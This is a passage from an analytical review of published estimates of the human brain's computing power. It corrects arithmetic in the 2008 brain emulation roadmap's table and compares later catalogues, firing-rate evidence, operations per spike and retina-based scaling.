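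The roadmap quotes Tuszynski correctly. Its memory entry of 8 × 10^19 bits is his 10^19 bytes, and the only imprecision is that he counts one operation per byte, where counting one per bit would give 8 × 10^28. The result depends heavily on his assumption that the states change every nanosecond. If they changed a hundred times a second, the firing rate Bostrom and Dix assume for neurons, the same bytes would give 10^21 FLOP/s, but a list that gave this as Tuszynski's estimate would misreport him.

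Tuszynski's estimate is weak because it treats changes of state as computation. He describes his figure as the "computational capability" inside the cell, but his calculation doesn't show that the brain uses this capability for anything a person does. Any warm object contains vast numbers of molecules that constantly change state. A commenter on the AI Impacts page argues that simulating three large molecules and the few thousand around them in real time takes a powerful computer, while a modest chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, an early microprocessor. That doesn't mean the molecules do more useful computing than the Z80. Carlsmith leaves microtubules out of the signalling mechanisms he discusses.

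Thagard makes a better case that his molecules compute, although his arithmetic is worse. He wanted to show that Kurzweil and Moravec had underestimated the brain by counting only its electrical signals. Proteins can act as switches, turning on or off when the cell attaches a phosphate group to them, and one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage of a reaction. He also cites a mathematical proof that chemical reactions can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can. Hormones and neurotransmitters affect mood, and mood affects how people solve problems and make decisions, so he concludes that chemistry matters to thinking in general.

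All of this supports the claim that a model of spikes alone may miss something, but it doesn't justify counting every protein as a processor, which Thagard concedes may not be legitimate. He multiplies a billion proteins in a typical cell by 100 billion neurons and writes 10^17, but the product is 10^20. He doesn't know how to estimate the number of neurons that a single hormone-secreting neuron might influence, but he supposes that it could be a million and multiplies his 10^17 by that to get 10^23 calculations per second. With the first product corrected, the same steps give 10^26.

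The roadmap repeats both the 10^17 and the 10^23 as Thagard wrote them, including his mistake. But the corrected 10^26 is no better as an estimate. The million is the number of neurons that one neuron reaches, and multiplying it by the number of proteins gives every protein in the brain a million targets. The calculation also has no rate, so calling the result "per second" assumes that each of these connections acts once a second. At Kurzweil's 200 times a second, the total would be 2 × 10^28, about the same as Tuszynski's. A rate suited to hormones would lower it, since Thagard himself notes that some of the brain's chemical messengers have effects lasting hours or days.

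How seriously to take rows like these depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. Some experts start with simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons before adding detail. Others start with the brain's full biological complexity and want strong reasons before leaving any of it out. Carlsmith places the neuroscientist Markus Meister in the first group, although Meister told him that protein circuits could in theory carry out complex chemical computations for the brain's tasks. For the second group, chemistry remains a reason to distrust low estimates, but neither Tuszynski nor Thagard provides a usable number for how much computing it would add.

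### Two rows with a missing factor

Seitz's estimate of 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second is the lowest single figure in the table and is almost certainly a mistake. It equals 50 billion neurons times 40 spikes per second, which is the number of spikes neurons send per second. Multiplying by the 20,000 synapses per neuron listed among the row's assumptions gives 4 × 10^16 synaptic operations per second for 50 billion neurons, 1.6 × 10^17 for 200 billion, and about 7 × 10^16 for the usual count of 86 billion.

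The memory entry in the same row confirms that the synapses belong in the calculation. A synapse with 256 distinguishable levels stores 8 bits, so 50 billion neurons with 20,000 such synapses each would store 8 × 10^15 bits, which is the table's upper figure. The lower figure, 4 × 10^15, is half that, presumably because "shared" means each synapse belongs to two neurons and should count only once. Halving the processing figure in the same way would still leave it at 2 × 10^16 or more, ten thousand times the figure in the table. The table alone doesn't show whether Seitz or the roadmap dropped the factor.

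The row without an author has a similar problem with time. It describes a brain of 10^11 neurons, each divided into 10^4 compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. At 1,200 operations per compartment, the total is the printed 1.2 × 10^18. But the 1,200 is Izhikevich's figure for one millisecond of activity, so a computer running at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s would need a second to simulate each millisecond. Real-time simulation would take a thousand times more, 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

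This correction also makes the row consistent with the lowest reading of level 5 in the level table, 10^21 FLOP/s. As printed, the two rows differ by almost four orders of magnitude.

The memory entry for this row is wrong by much more. Each compartment has 4 variables and 10 parameters at one byte each, or 112 bits in total. For 10^15 compartments that makes 1.12 × 10^17 bits, but the table prints 1.12 × 10^28. The printed figure is too large by a factor of exactly 10^11, the number of neurons, so someone probably multiplied by that number twice. The corrected figure equals 14,000 terabytes, close to the 10,000 that the roadmap gives elsewhere for level 5. The printed figure exceeds even the storage the roadmap gives for tracking every molecule in the brain.

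### Where the sixteen orders of magnitude come from

None of these corrections changes either end of the range. The top is Tuszynski's 10^28, which the roadmap copied accurately. The bottom is 10^12, the lower end of Merkle's retina estimate, and the incorrect figure printed for Seitz is close to it but higher. The printed figures are too low in all three processing rows with large errors (Thagard's, Seitz's and the unattributed one), so correcting them raises estimates in the middle of the table.

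The table's lowest estimate, from Merkle, and its highest, from Tuszynski, both assume a brain of ten billion neurons. Merkle scaled up from a retina of 10^8 nerve cells and allowed for 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in the brain, so his lowest figure treats the brain as 100 times the size of the retina. With 86 billion neurons, the brain is 860 times the size of the retina, and his method gives about 9 × 10^12 operations per second. The same update raises Tuszynski's figure to about 9 × 10^28, so the two estimates remain sixteen orders of magnitude apart.

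Ten of the range's sixteen orders of magnitude come from two authors, Tuszynski and Thagard, who counted molecules as processors. Without Tuszynski, the highest printed figure is Thagard's 10^23, which is five orders of magnitude lower. Without Thagard as well, it is 1.2 × 10^18, another five lower. The unattributed row, once corrected, gives 1.2 × 10^21, which falls between those two figures. It has a much sounder basis than Tuszynski's and Thagard's estimates, but it is the compute needed to simulate neurons in great electrical detail, and nobody has shown that matching what a brain can do requires that much detail.

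The other ten rows count spikes or synaptic events, scale up from the retina, or limit signalling by the energy it uses. If each of their units counts as one FLOP, they run from 10^12 to about 10^18 FLOP/s. Even this range is wide in large part because of its extremes. The 10^18 is the top of Malickas's range and requires every neuron to have 10,000 synapses and fire a thousand times a second. The 10^12 is Merkle's figure for a brain with about an eighth as many neurons as a human brain.

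## The catalogues made after 2008

Three later collections started from the roadmap's appendix table: the 2012 nanorobot paper, the AI Impacts page and Carlsmith's review. They added some estimates and dropped others, and corrections made in one were not always carried over to the next. The 2025 *State of Brain Emulation Report* mostly calculated new figures instead of collecting existing ones.

### What happened to the rows

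AI Impacts (2015) published its page on 26 July 2015 and last updated it on 6 July 2019. It reproduced the whole appendix table without identifying the estimates it did not find credible. Martins and colleagues had adapted the same table more freely in 2012.

The most useful change Martins and colleagues made was to the row for Seitz, which the roadmap gives as 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second. According to them, Seitz multiplied 5 × 10^13 synapses in the visual cortex by 40 spikes a second to get 2 × 10^15 updates a second, and put the whole brain at 2 × 10^16. They also list a higher figure from Seitz, 2 × 10^18, which assumes 200 spikes a second. So Seitz did count synapses, and the roadmap probably left out the number of synapses per neuron. AI Impacts nevertheless reproduced the roadmap's figure in 2015, and Carlsmith quotes the roadmap's entry for Seitz in an endnote.

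Martins and colleagues also restored Merkle's count of 10^16 synapse operations per second, which the roadmap had left out. They added 3.6 × 10^15 from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who multiplied 2.4 × 10^14 synapses in each half of the cortex by 7.5 spikes a second. Another new row describes Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that microtubules use quantum effects, but gives no rate. The list drops Robert Freitas's estimate of 10^14 bits per second, although he co-wrote the paper.

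The roadmap's only figure for John von Neumann is a memory estimate of 2.8 × 10^20 bits, the storage needed for every nerve impulse of a lifetime. Martins and colleagues divided this by 60 years to get 1.48 × 10^11 bits per second. The result is close to the rate von Neumann started from, which Carlsmith quotes as about 14 bits per second for each of 10^10 nerve cells, or 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second in total.

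Carlsmith's list introduced two new discrepancies. He gives 10^21 operations per second for both Thagard and Tuszynski, whose own articles give 10^23 and 10^28.

| Collection | Kept | Changed | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Most processing rows of the appendix table | Seitz, to 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^18; Moravec, from MIPS to FLOP/s; von Neumann, from memory to a rate | Merkle's synapse count; Sarpeshkar; Hameroff and Penrose | Freitas; the level table |
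| AI Impacts, 2015 to 2019 | The whole appendix table; levels 4, 5 and 6 of the level table | Nothing | Drexler; a conversion from TEPS | The other levels; the changes and additions of 2012 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Most spike counts; the retina estimates; the range of the level table | Thagard and Tuszynski, both to 10^21 | Newer spike counts; brain simulations; energy limits; four more figures by Kurzweil | Seitz and Fiala, except in an endnote; Hameroff and Penrose |
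| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | The level table from 10^15 to 10^30 | Nothing | Calculations for two kinds of brain model | The 10^43 row; other authors' processing estimates |

### Four ranges from one literature

Each collection gives a different spread of estimates, although the collections share most of their material.

AI Impacts gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The range leaves out two rows of the roadmap's level table, 10^30 for level 9 and 10^43 for single molecules. Including them would widen it from 16 orders of magnitude to 31.

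AI Impacts doesn't explain the omission, but it quotes only the three levels that the Oxford workshop thought most plausible: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. Ignoring a level that hardly anyone at the workshop thought necessary is reasonable, but the same test would also remove Tuszynski's 10^28, the top of the range, because the roadmap puts it at level 10. The top would then fall to 10^25. The page applies the test only to the roadmap's own estimates.

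Martins and colleagues give a range of 1.48 × 10^11 to 3.2 × 10^29 bits per second, which is more than a hundred times wider than the roadmap's. Part of the extra width comes from von Neumann's low figure, and the rest from a change of units. To convert FLOP/s to bits per second, they multiplied by 32, the number of bits in a single-precision floating point number, so Tuszynski's 10^28 became 3.2 × 10^29. They converted several rows that the roadmap gives in FLOP/s but left those in synaptic operations unchanged. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 therefore grew to 6.4 × 10^17 while Dix's 10^16, which counts much the same events, stayed the same, and the ratio between the two estimates rose from 2 to 64.

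Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range for a human brain as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the last figure in the level table, 10^43. They don't explain why they dropped it, though they argue elsewhere that simulating even one neuron atom by atom, for long enough to be useful, currently seems unrealistic. They also repeat an error from the appendix table by ending their range for the brain's storage needs at 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is too large by a factor of 10^11.

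*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives the narrowest range, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s for "the literature". None of the collections supports this range for all published estimates. It better describes the estimates that count spikes through synapses.

### Two counts of the same signals

Martins and colleagues listed other people's estimates and also made their own. They divided the brain into its main regions and neuron types, estimated a firing rate and an information rate for each, and added up the results. Their totals were (4.31 ± 0.86) × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second and (5.52 ± 1.13) × 10^16 bits per second. That is an average of about 13 bits per spike, whereas Freitas had assumed one. They argue that a spike carries information in its shape as well as its timing, because small differences in shape can alter when calcium enters the synapse and so change the receiving neuron's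 response.

The bit rate is the data their robots would have to record, not the computation a brain performs. The plan puts one robot at each synapse. They call their result an upper limit because, as they point out in a footnote, thousands of synapses share the same spiking neuron, so most of the robots would record copies of the same signal. Recording each neuron once would reduce the data by a factor of thousands.

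AI Impacts made a similar count for a different purpose, to estimate how fast the brain moves information internally. *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer moves through a network of connections. Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and AI Impacts suspected that communication limits the brain as well. It also thought communication would be easier to measure, since spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, whereas nobody knows how many "operations" a brain performs.

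Computers get their TEPS scores from a benchmark called Graph 500. The computer builds a large random network, picks 64 starting points and searches outward from each of them, following every link. The score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't run this test, but AI Impacts treats neurons as the points of a network and synapses as its links, so that each spike through a synapse counts as one link followed:

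TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The highest figure is 36 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates of firing rate vary by a factor of 20. Sequoia, the computer with the best score in November 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is within the brain's range.

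AI Impacts lists several assumptions behind the count. The count leaves out communication within neurons. It assumes that following a link does as much as a spike, although a spike's timing might carry extra information. One of the page's authors expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two. The count also assumes that the average synapse is as active as the average neuron, which would be wrong if more active neurons have more synapses. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per point, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, but AI Impacts expects this to make little difference because search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

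AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no estimates of the total communication within the brain. Martins and colleagues had published one in 2012, three years earlier, and it is 7 to 240 times higher than AI Impacts' own estimate. Both estimates are counts of the same event, so different definitions can't explain the gap. The 20 percent margin of error on the 2012 figure is much too small to cover the real uncertainty, since even the top of the AI Impacts range is far below that figure.

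### From TEPS to FLOP/s

To convert its count into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two ratings of eight supercomputers. They achieved between one and two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9. If brains have the same ratio, then

FLOP/s = TEPS × 10^12 / (1.9 × 10^9) ≈ 526 × TEPS

and the brain's 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS become about 0.9 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The page mentions the ratio of 1.7 in its main text but calculates with 1.9. Using 1.7 would raise the result by about 12 percent, which is negligible here.

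The assumption that brains have the same ratio as computers matters far more, and AI Impacts states that it has not investigated how likely this is. There is good reason to doubt it, since the ratio reflects what engineers chose to build. AI Impacts quotes Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, who complained of a "tremendous imbalance" between how fast computers calculate and how fast they move data. If a brain has less spare capacity for arithmetic than a supercomputer, the conversion overestimates its FLOP/s.

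The ratio also changes over time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between processors 1.4-fold. If TEPS scores grow at the same rate as either bandwidth, FLOP/s per TEPS rises by a factor of about 20 to 45 in a decade. Someone repeating the calculation with newer computers would then assign many more FLOP/s to the same brain, even though the estimate should not depend on when the computers were built.

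The TEPS measure, which AI Impacts presented as a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of the brain's computing, uses a count that is hardly independent of them. Merkle's 10^16 synapse operations per second is also a number of synapses multiplied by a firing rate, with higher values for both. The TEPS conversion differs in that it amounts to counting about 526 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, where most authors count one. At 526 FLOP per spike, the count by Martins and colleagues would come to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, compared with 4 × 10^15 at one. So the TEPS estimate agrees with figures near 10^16 only because its low count of spikes offsets its high number of FLOP per spike.

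### Sorting by method

The roadmap tags most rows of its appendix table by level of detail. Carlsmith sorted his collection into four groups by how each author had reached a number. The names of the first two, mechanistic and functional, came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts and events and assigns operations to each. The functional method finds a computation that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method bounds the brain's computation by its energy use and the laws of physics. The fourth group is the communication method, whose only entry is the TEPS conversion.

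The sorting shows that agreement among authors is weak evidence for an estimate, because nine of them use the same method, multiplying synapses by firing rates: Merkle, Freitas, Sarpeshkar, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Dix, Malickas, the chip designer Carver Mead and the physicist Max Tegmark. Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of the nine is a good guide. The shared method was harder to see in the roadmap's table, because the level tags put Bostrom's count of synaptic signals at level 5, alongside models that calculate the currents inside a neuron.

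Carlsmith notes that different synapse counts and firing rates explain most of the spread in the nine results, from 10^12 to 10^17, but the lowest result seems to have another cause. Freitas divided his 10^14 bits per second by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word and called the result "about one teraflop", or 10^12 FLOP/s. The lowest of the nine is 10^14 when measured in spikes through synapses per second, so about two of the five orders of magnitude come from Freitas's conversion from bits per second to FLOP/s.

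The functional estimates are lower as a group. Merkle's and Moravec's retina calculations, three estimates by Kurzweil and Drexler's comparison with AI systems all give 10^15 FLOP/s or less. Estimates for brain simulations are higher. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who ran large simulations at IBM, estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram gave 10^18 for a very detailed simulation and, in a 2018 talk, about 4 × 10^29 for a molecular one. The roadmap gives 10^43 for a simulation at the level of single molecules, about thirteen orders of magnitude more than Markram's molecular estimate.

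Two entries are upper limits: Sandberg's 2016 figure of about 2 × 10^22 information-erasing operations per second, and De Castro's 2013 figure of 10^23. Both follow from the minimum energy that such an operation can use. In a single list they would look like very high estimates of what the brain does, and an average that included them would mix limits with estimates.

Carlsmith lists five estimates by Kurzweil, which range from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second depending on the method. Kurzweil reached 10^14 by scaling up from sound localisation, and again in a later estimate for what he calls pattern recognisers in the cortex. He got 10^15 from a simulated piece of cerebellum and 2 × 10^16 from his 1999 count of connections. In 2005 he allowed a thousand calculations per spike through a synapse, to cover interactions within dendrites, and reached 10^19 as an upper bound for simulating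 a particular personality.

Carlsmith doesn't take his own figure from the catalogue. He found most of its estimates informal, with little justification for their methods, and had not investigated how their various units compare with FLOP/s. Later in his report, he separately discusses the estimates he thought worth taking seriously.

### Calculating instead of collecting

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford for another workshop on brain emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the 2008 roadmap as, to the organisers' knowledge, the last comprehensive evaluation of the field. Carlsmith had by then revisited the question of computing power, but for task performance rather than emulation. One speaker, Michael Andregg, divided an emulation's hardware needs into memory, connections and processors, and argued that most estimates overlook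 communication.

Zanichelli and colleagues filled part of this gap with a preprint in October 2025 and a final version in January 2026, accompanied by 24 open datasets. For their chapter on hardware, they chose two kinds of model, counted the operations needed to update each neuron and synapse, and multiplied by the number of neurons and synapses in a worm, a fly, a mouse and a human. The chapter does not list other authors' figures.

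The simpler model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The more complex one divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither includes the slower changes that store new memories, the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons, or the brain's non-neuronal cells. An emulation could therefore need more compute than even the more complex model.

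For a human brain, they conclude that a program updating everything at fixed time steps would need a very large cluster, but that xAI's Colossus would be large enough. They give Colossus, which has 100,000 processors, a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. These are 16-bit operations, which are less precise and require less computing power than the 64-bit operations used in traditional supercomputer ratings, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the roadmap's.

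In the companion essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the report's project lead, gives a more specific number. The essay puts a human brain made of the simplest neurons at about 10^19 FLOP/s, with 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The compute figure is the one that should have appeared in the roadmap's level 4 row, and is ten times the 10^18 that AI Impacts and Carlsmith copied. The essay also gives a lower figure of one million to ten million operations per second for a simple neuron, or about 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 for 86 billion neurons.

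Schons doesn't reconcile the two, but synapses could account for the difference. At 10,000 time steps a second, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 12,000 operations per neuron per step, enough to update several thousand synapses at a few operations each, whether or not a spike has arrived.

Much of this updating may be unnecessary. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated their calculations for event-driven programs, which update a synapse only when it receives a spike, and found that the compute required fell by a few orders of magnitude. A hundredfold to thousandfold reduction would bring 10^19 FLOP/s down to between 10^16 and 10^17. They caution that such programs are still uncommon, and that tracking events can cancel the gain in dense networks with many spikes.

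New single estimates also continue to appear. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. That is the maximum rate physically possible, because a neuron needs a short pause after each spike. The paper also derives a second estimate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, from the brain's storage capacity. The stated inputs for this estimate, 7.5 × 10^18 bytes handled as 64-bit numbers every 50 milliseconds, give a result three times as large, so the formula may count three numbers per operation.

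The result of the first route depends largely on the assumed firing rate. If a neuron performs operations only when it fires, and it fires twice a second (the top of AI Impacts' range), the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

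## How the choice of method sets the number

Authors who count spikes through synapses nearly all use the same formula:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

A tenfold error in any of these inputs causes a tenfold error in the result. The five estimates below show how differently authors have chosen them. Freitas and Bostrom counted information in bits, and the table treats one bit as one operation, as Bostrom did.

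| Author | Neurons × synapses per neuron | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas (1996) | 10^10 × 1,000 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Dix (2005) | 10^10 × 10,000 | 10^14 | 100 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Merkle (1989) | Not given | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^11 × 1,000 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^11 × 5,000 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17, rounded to 10^17 |

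Kurzweil assumes ten times as many neurons as Freitas and a firing rate twenty times as high, so his result is 200 times as high. Dix keeps Freitas's 10^10 neurons but assumes ten times as many synapses per neuron and ten times the firing rate, so his result is 100 times as high as Freitas's. Dix and Kurzweil use the same total number of synapses, so their results differ only because Kurzweil assumes twice the firing rate. Bostrom uses Dix's firing rate but assumes five times as many synapses and counts five operations per spike, so his result is 25 times as high as Dix's.

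Two estimates can also reach the same total from different assumptions about the brain. Merkle and Dix both get 10^16, but Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses, and Dix assumes each synapse receives spikes ten times as often. Carver Mead's 1990 estimate is also 10^16, although his inputs of 10^16 synapses and ten spikes a second multiply to 10^17. Carlsmith notes that something in Mead's estimate appears to be wrong. If Mead meant 10^15 synapses, his calculation is the same as Merkle's.

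Synapses are hard to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Most of the sources Carlsmith found give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and a total of 10^14 to 10^15. Freitas's total of 10^13 is well below that range, and the other four totals are within it. The firing rate is more uncertain than the synapse count.

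### Replacing the firing rate

Three of the five authors assume that an average neuron fires 100 or 200 times a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10.

In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the brain's energy supply to estimate how often neurons fire. Each spike lets ions flow across the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back, so the energy supply limits the firing rate. Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex. Even with inputs that all tend to underestimate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. He estimated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

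If Lennie is even roughly right, cortical neurons don't average 100 spikes a second. Recordings may still show higher rates than his because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent", firing so rarely that recordings miss them. The large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum are a known exception to these low rates. Lennie's figures cover only the cortex, whereas the formula applies one rate to the whole brain.

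The next table keeps each author's other inputs and replaces only the firing rate.

| Author | With the author's own rate | At 0.94 spikes per second | At 0.16 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^14 | 9.4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Dix | 10^16 | 9.4 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Merkle | 10^16 | 9.4 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 9.4 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Bostrom | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^14 |

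At a firing rate of 0.94 spikes per second, only Bostrom's estimate stays above 10^15, and only because he counts each spike as five operations. At 0.16, all five estimates are below 10^15. The highest is 250 times the lowest, down from 2,500 times, so most of the remaining spread comes from the number of synapses.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy evidence and uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second per neuron. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He thinks 10 spikes per second is possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and he considers 100 too high.

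Synapse count and firing rate may not be independent. Each spike through a synapse uses energy, so a brain with more synapses per neuron can sustain fewer spikes. Carlsmith raises the possibility that 10,000 synapses per neuron is incompatible with a high average firing rate. If so, multiplying the highest synapse count by the highest firing rate gives an estimate for a brain that the body couldn't power.

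Merkle's energy method, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second for the brain, uses neither input. It differs from the thermodynamic limits on computing because Merkle used the energy a spike requires in a real axon, not the minimum that physics allows.

Lennie's work suggests that Merkle's allocation of 10 of the brain's 25 watts to useful computation was too high. In the cortex, Lennie attributed 13 percent of energy use to spikes, another 13 percent to reversing the ion flows they cause, and 28 percent to maintaining the neurons' resting voltage. If the whole brain divided its energy the same way, spikes would use between 3 and 6.5 watts, and Merkle's limit would fall to between about 6 × 10^14 and 1.3 × 10^15. That is close to the top of Carlsmith's range, but both figures rely on energy use, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

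### Operations per spike

The simplest argument for counting one FLOP per spike is that a program can represent a spike's effect by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either occurs or doesn't. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough for this addition, since most of the evidence he cites on synaptic weights and membrane voltages suggests a resolution of 7 bits or fewer.

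This model leaves out several things that synapses do. A spike does not always release neurotransmitter, and the probability of release ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. The effect on the receiving cell also takes time to rise and fade as ion channels open and close. Paul Christiano thought a program could reproduce the randomness of release with little computation, while the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates that randomness in more complicated ways.

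Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate rose between 1997 and 2010 because he assigned more operations to each spike. In 1997 he counted 3.6 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, with one operation each. In 2010 he counted only a third as many, using 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and five spikes a second, but he assigned about 50 FLOP to each spike: one for multiplying by the synaptic weight, 40 for the way the effect changes over 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 for learning. This gave 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he presented as a lower bound.

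Carlsmith uses 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The upper figure covers Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 and leaves room for other complications. He expects learning to fit within the same range. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to recent activity on both sides takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and the method that trains most artificial neural networks roughly doubles the compute needed to run one. But he regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties, partly because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain does it.

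Carlsmith multiplies 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second by 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His upper figure assumes 10^15 synapses, one spike a second and 100 operations per spike. An estimate that uses the older firing rate of 100 spikes a second can reach the same figure with one operation per spike. The totals match because the differences in firing rate and operations per spike cancel, so the overlap between his range and the older estimates doesn't mean that they support each other.

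### Counting every time step

All of these estimates count spikes, whereas the roadmap's level table updates every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must still be multiplied by the FLOP per update. If spikes arrive 0.1 to 1 times a second, each synapse is updated 1,000 to 10,000 times per spike. Choosing to count time steps instead of spikes can therefore change the result more than any difference between the five authors' inputs.

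Carlsmith, who counts spikes, compares the extra updates to the wasteful multiplications by zero that AI hardware often performs. The chip maker Cerebras has claimed that ordinary hardware wastes 50 to 98 percent of its multiplications this way. Engineers can try to remove that waste, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think the brain's abilities depend on it. But the decision to count spikes is the first item in his list of ways his range could be too low.

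Shorter time steps would make the difference larger. Neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If every synapse in a human brain needed steps that short, a simulation would need 10^19 to 10^20 updates per second. But such precision may be rare, or the owl may achieve it by combining many less precise signals. In either case, the whole brain wouldn't need such short steps.

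Time steps also affect whether an estimate can leave out the computation that decides when each neuron fires. Although a brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, a program that checks every millisecond whether each of 10^11 neurons fires does so 10^14 times a second, which is within Carlsmith's range for the number of spikes through synapses per second. The compute needed for these checks depends on the neuron model. The simplest units from artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, need about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Eugene Izhikevich's model needs about 10^15, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, treating each neuron as a single compartment, needs about 10^17.

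Even this computation for neurons might be avoidable. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then work out all its spikes for that period. Sarpeshkar appears to assume that the program has to run a millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, this would reduce the required computation from about 10^17 FLOP/s to 10^14.

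### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method scales up from one part of the brain, usually the retina, and doesn't require a count of spikes. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It takes in light through about 100 million receptor cells, processes the signals in two further layers, and sends the results to the brain along about a million optic nerve fibres. Researchers can control its input and measure its output, which they can rarely do deeper in the brain.

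Hans Moravec treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He assumed ten detections per second for every fibre, because people can't tell separate images apart at more than about ten a second:

10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 detections per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the retina performs about 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up by weight. On his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which he rounded to 100,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Merkle estimated that the retina performs about 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure, but he scaled up by the number of nerve cells, a factor of 100 to 10,000, and got 10^12 to 10^14.

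The measure used to scale from the retina to the brain can matter as much as the estimate for the retina. Moravec used 0.02 grams for the retina's weight, but Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams, which would reduce Moravec's total to about 4 × 10^12. Carlsmith calculated that scaling the same 10^9 calculations by neurons gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. Moravec preferred weight and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and closely packed. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and brain have different structures and constraints, and argued for counting neurons.

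Moravec's figure also leaves out some of what the retina does. The retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points. Ten images a second may also be too few, since Moravec acknowledged that people can see flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

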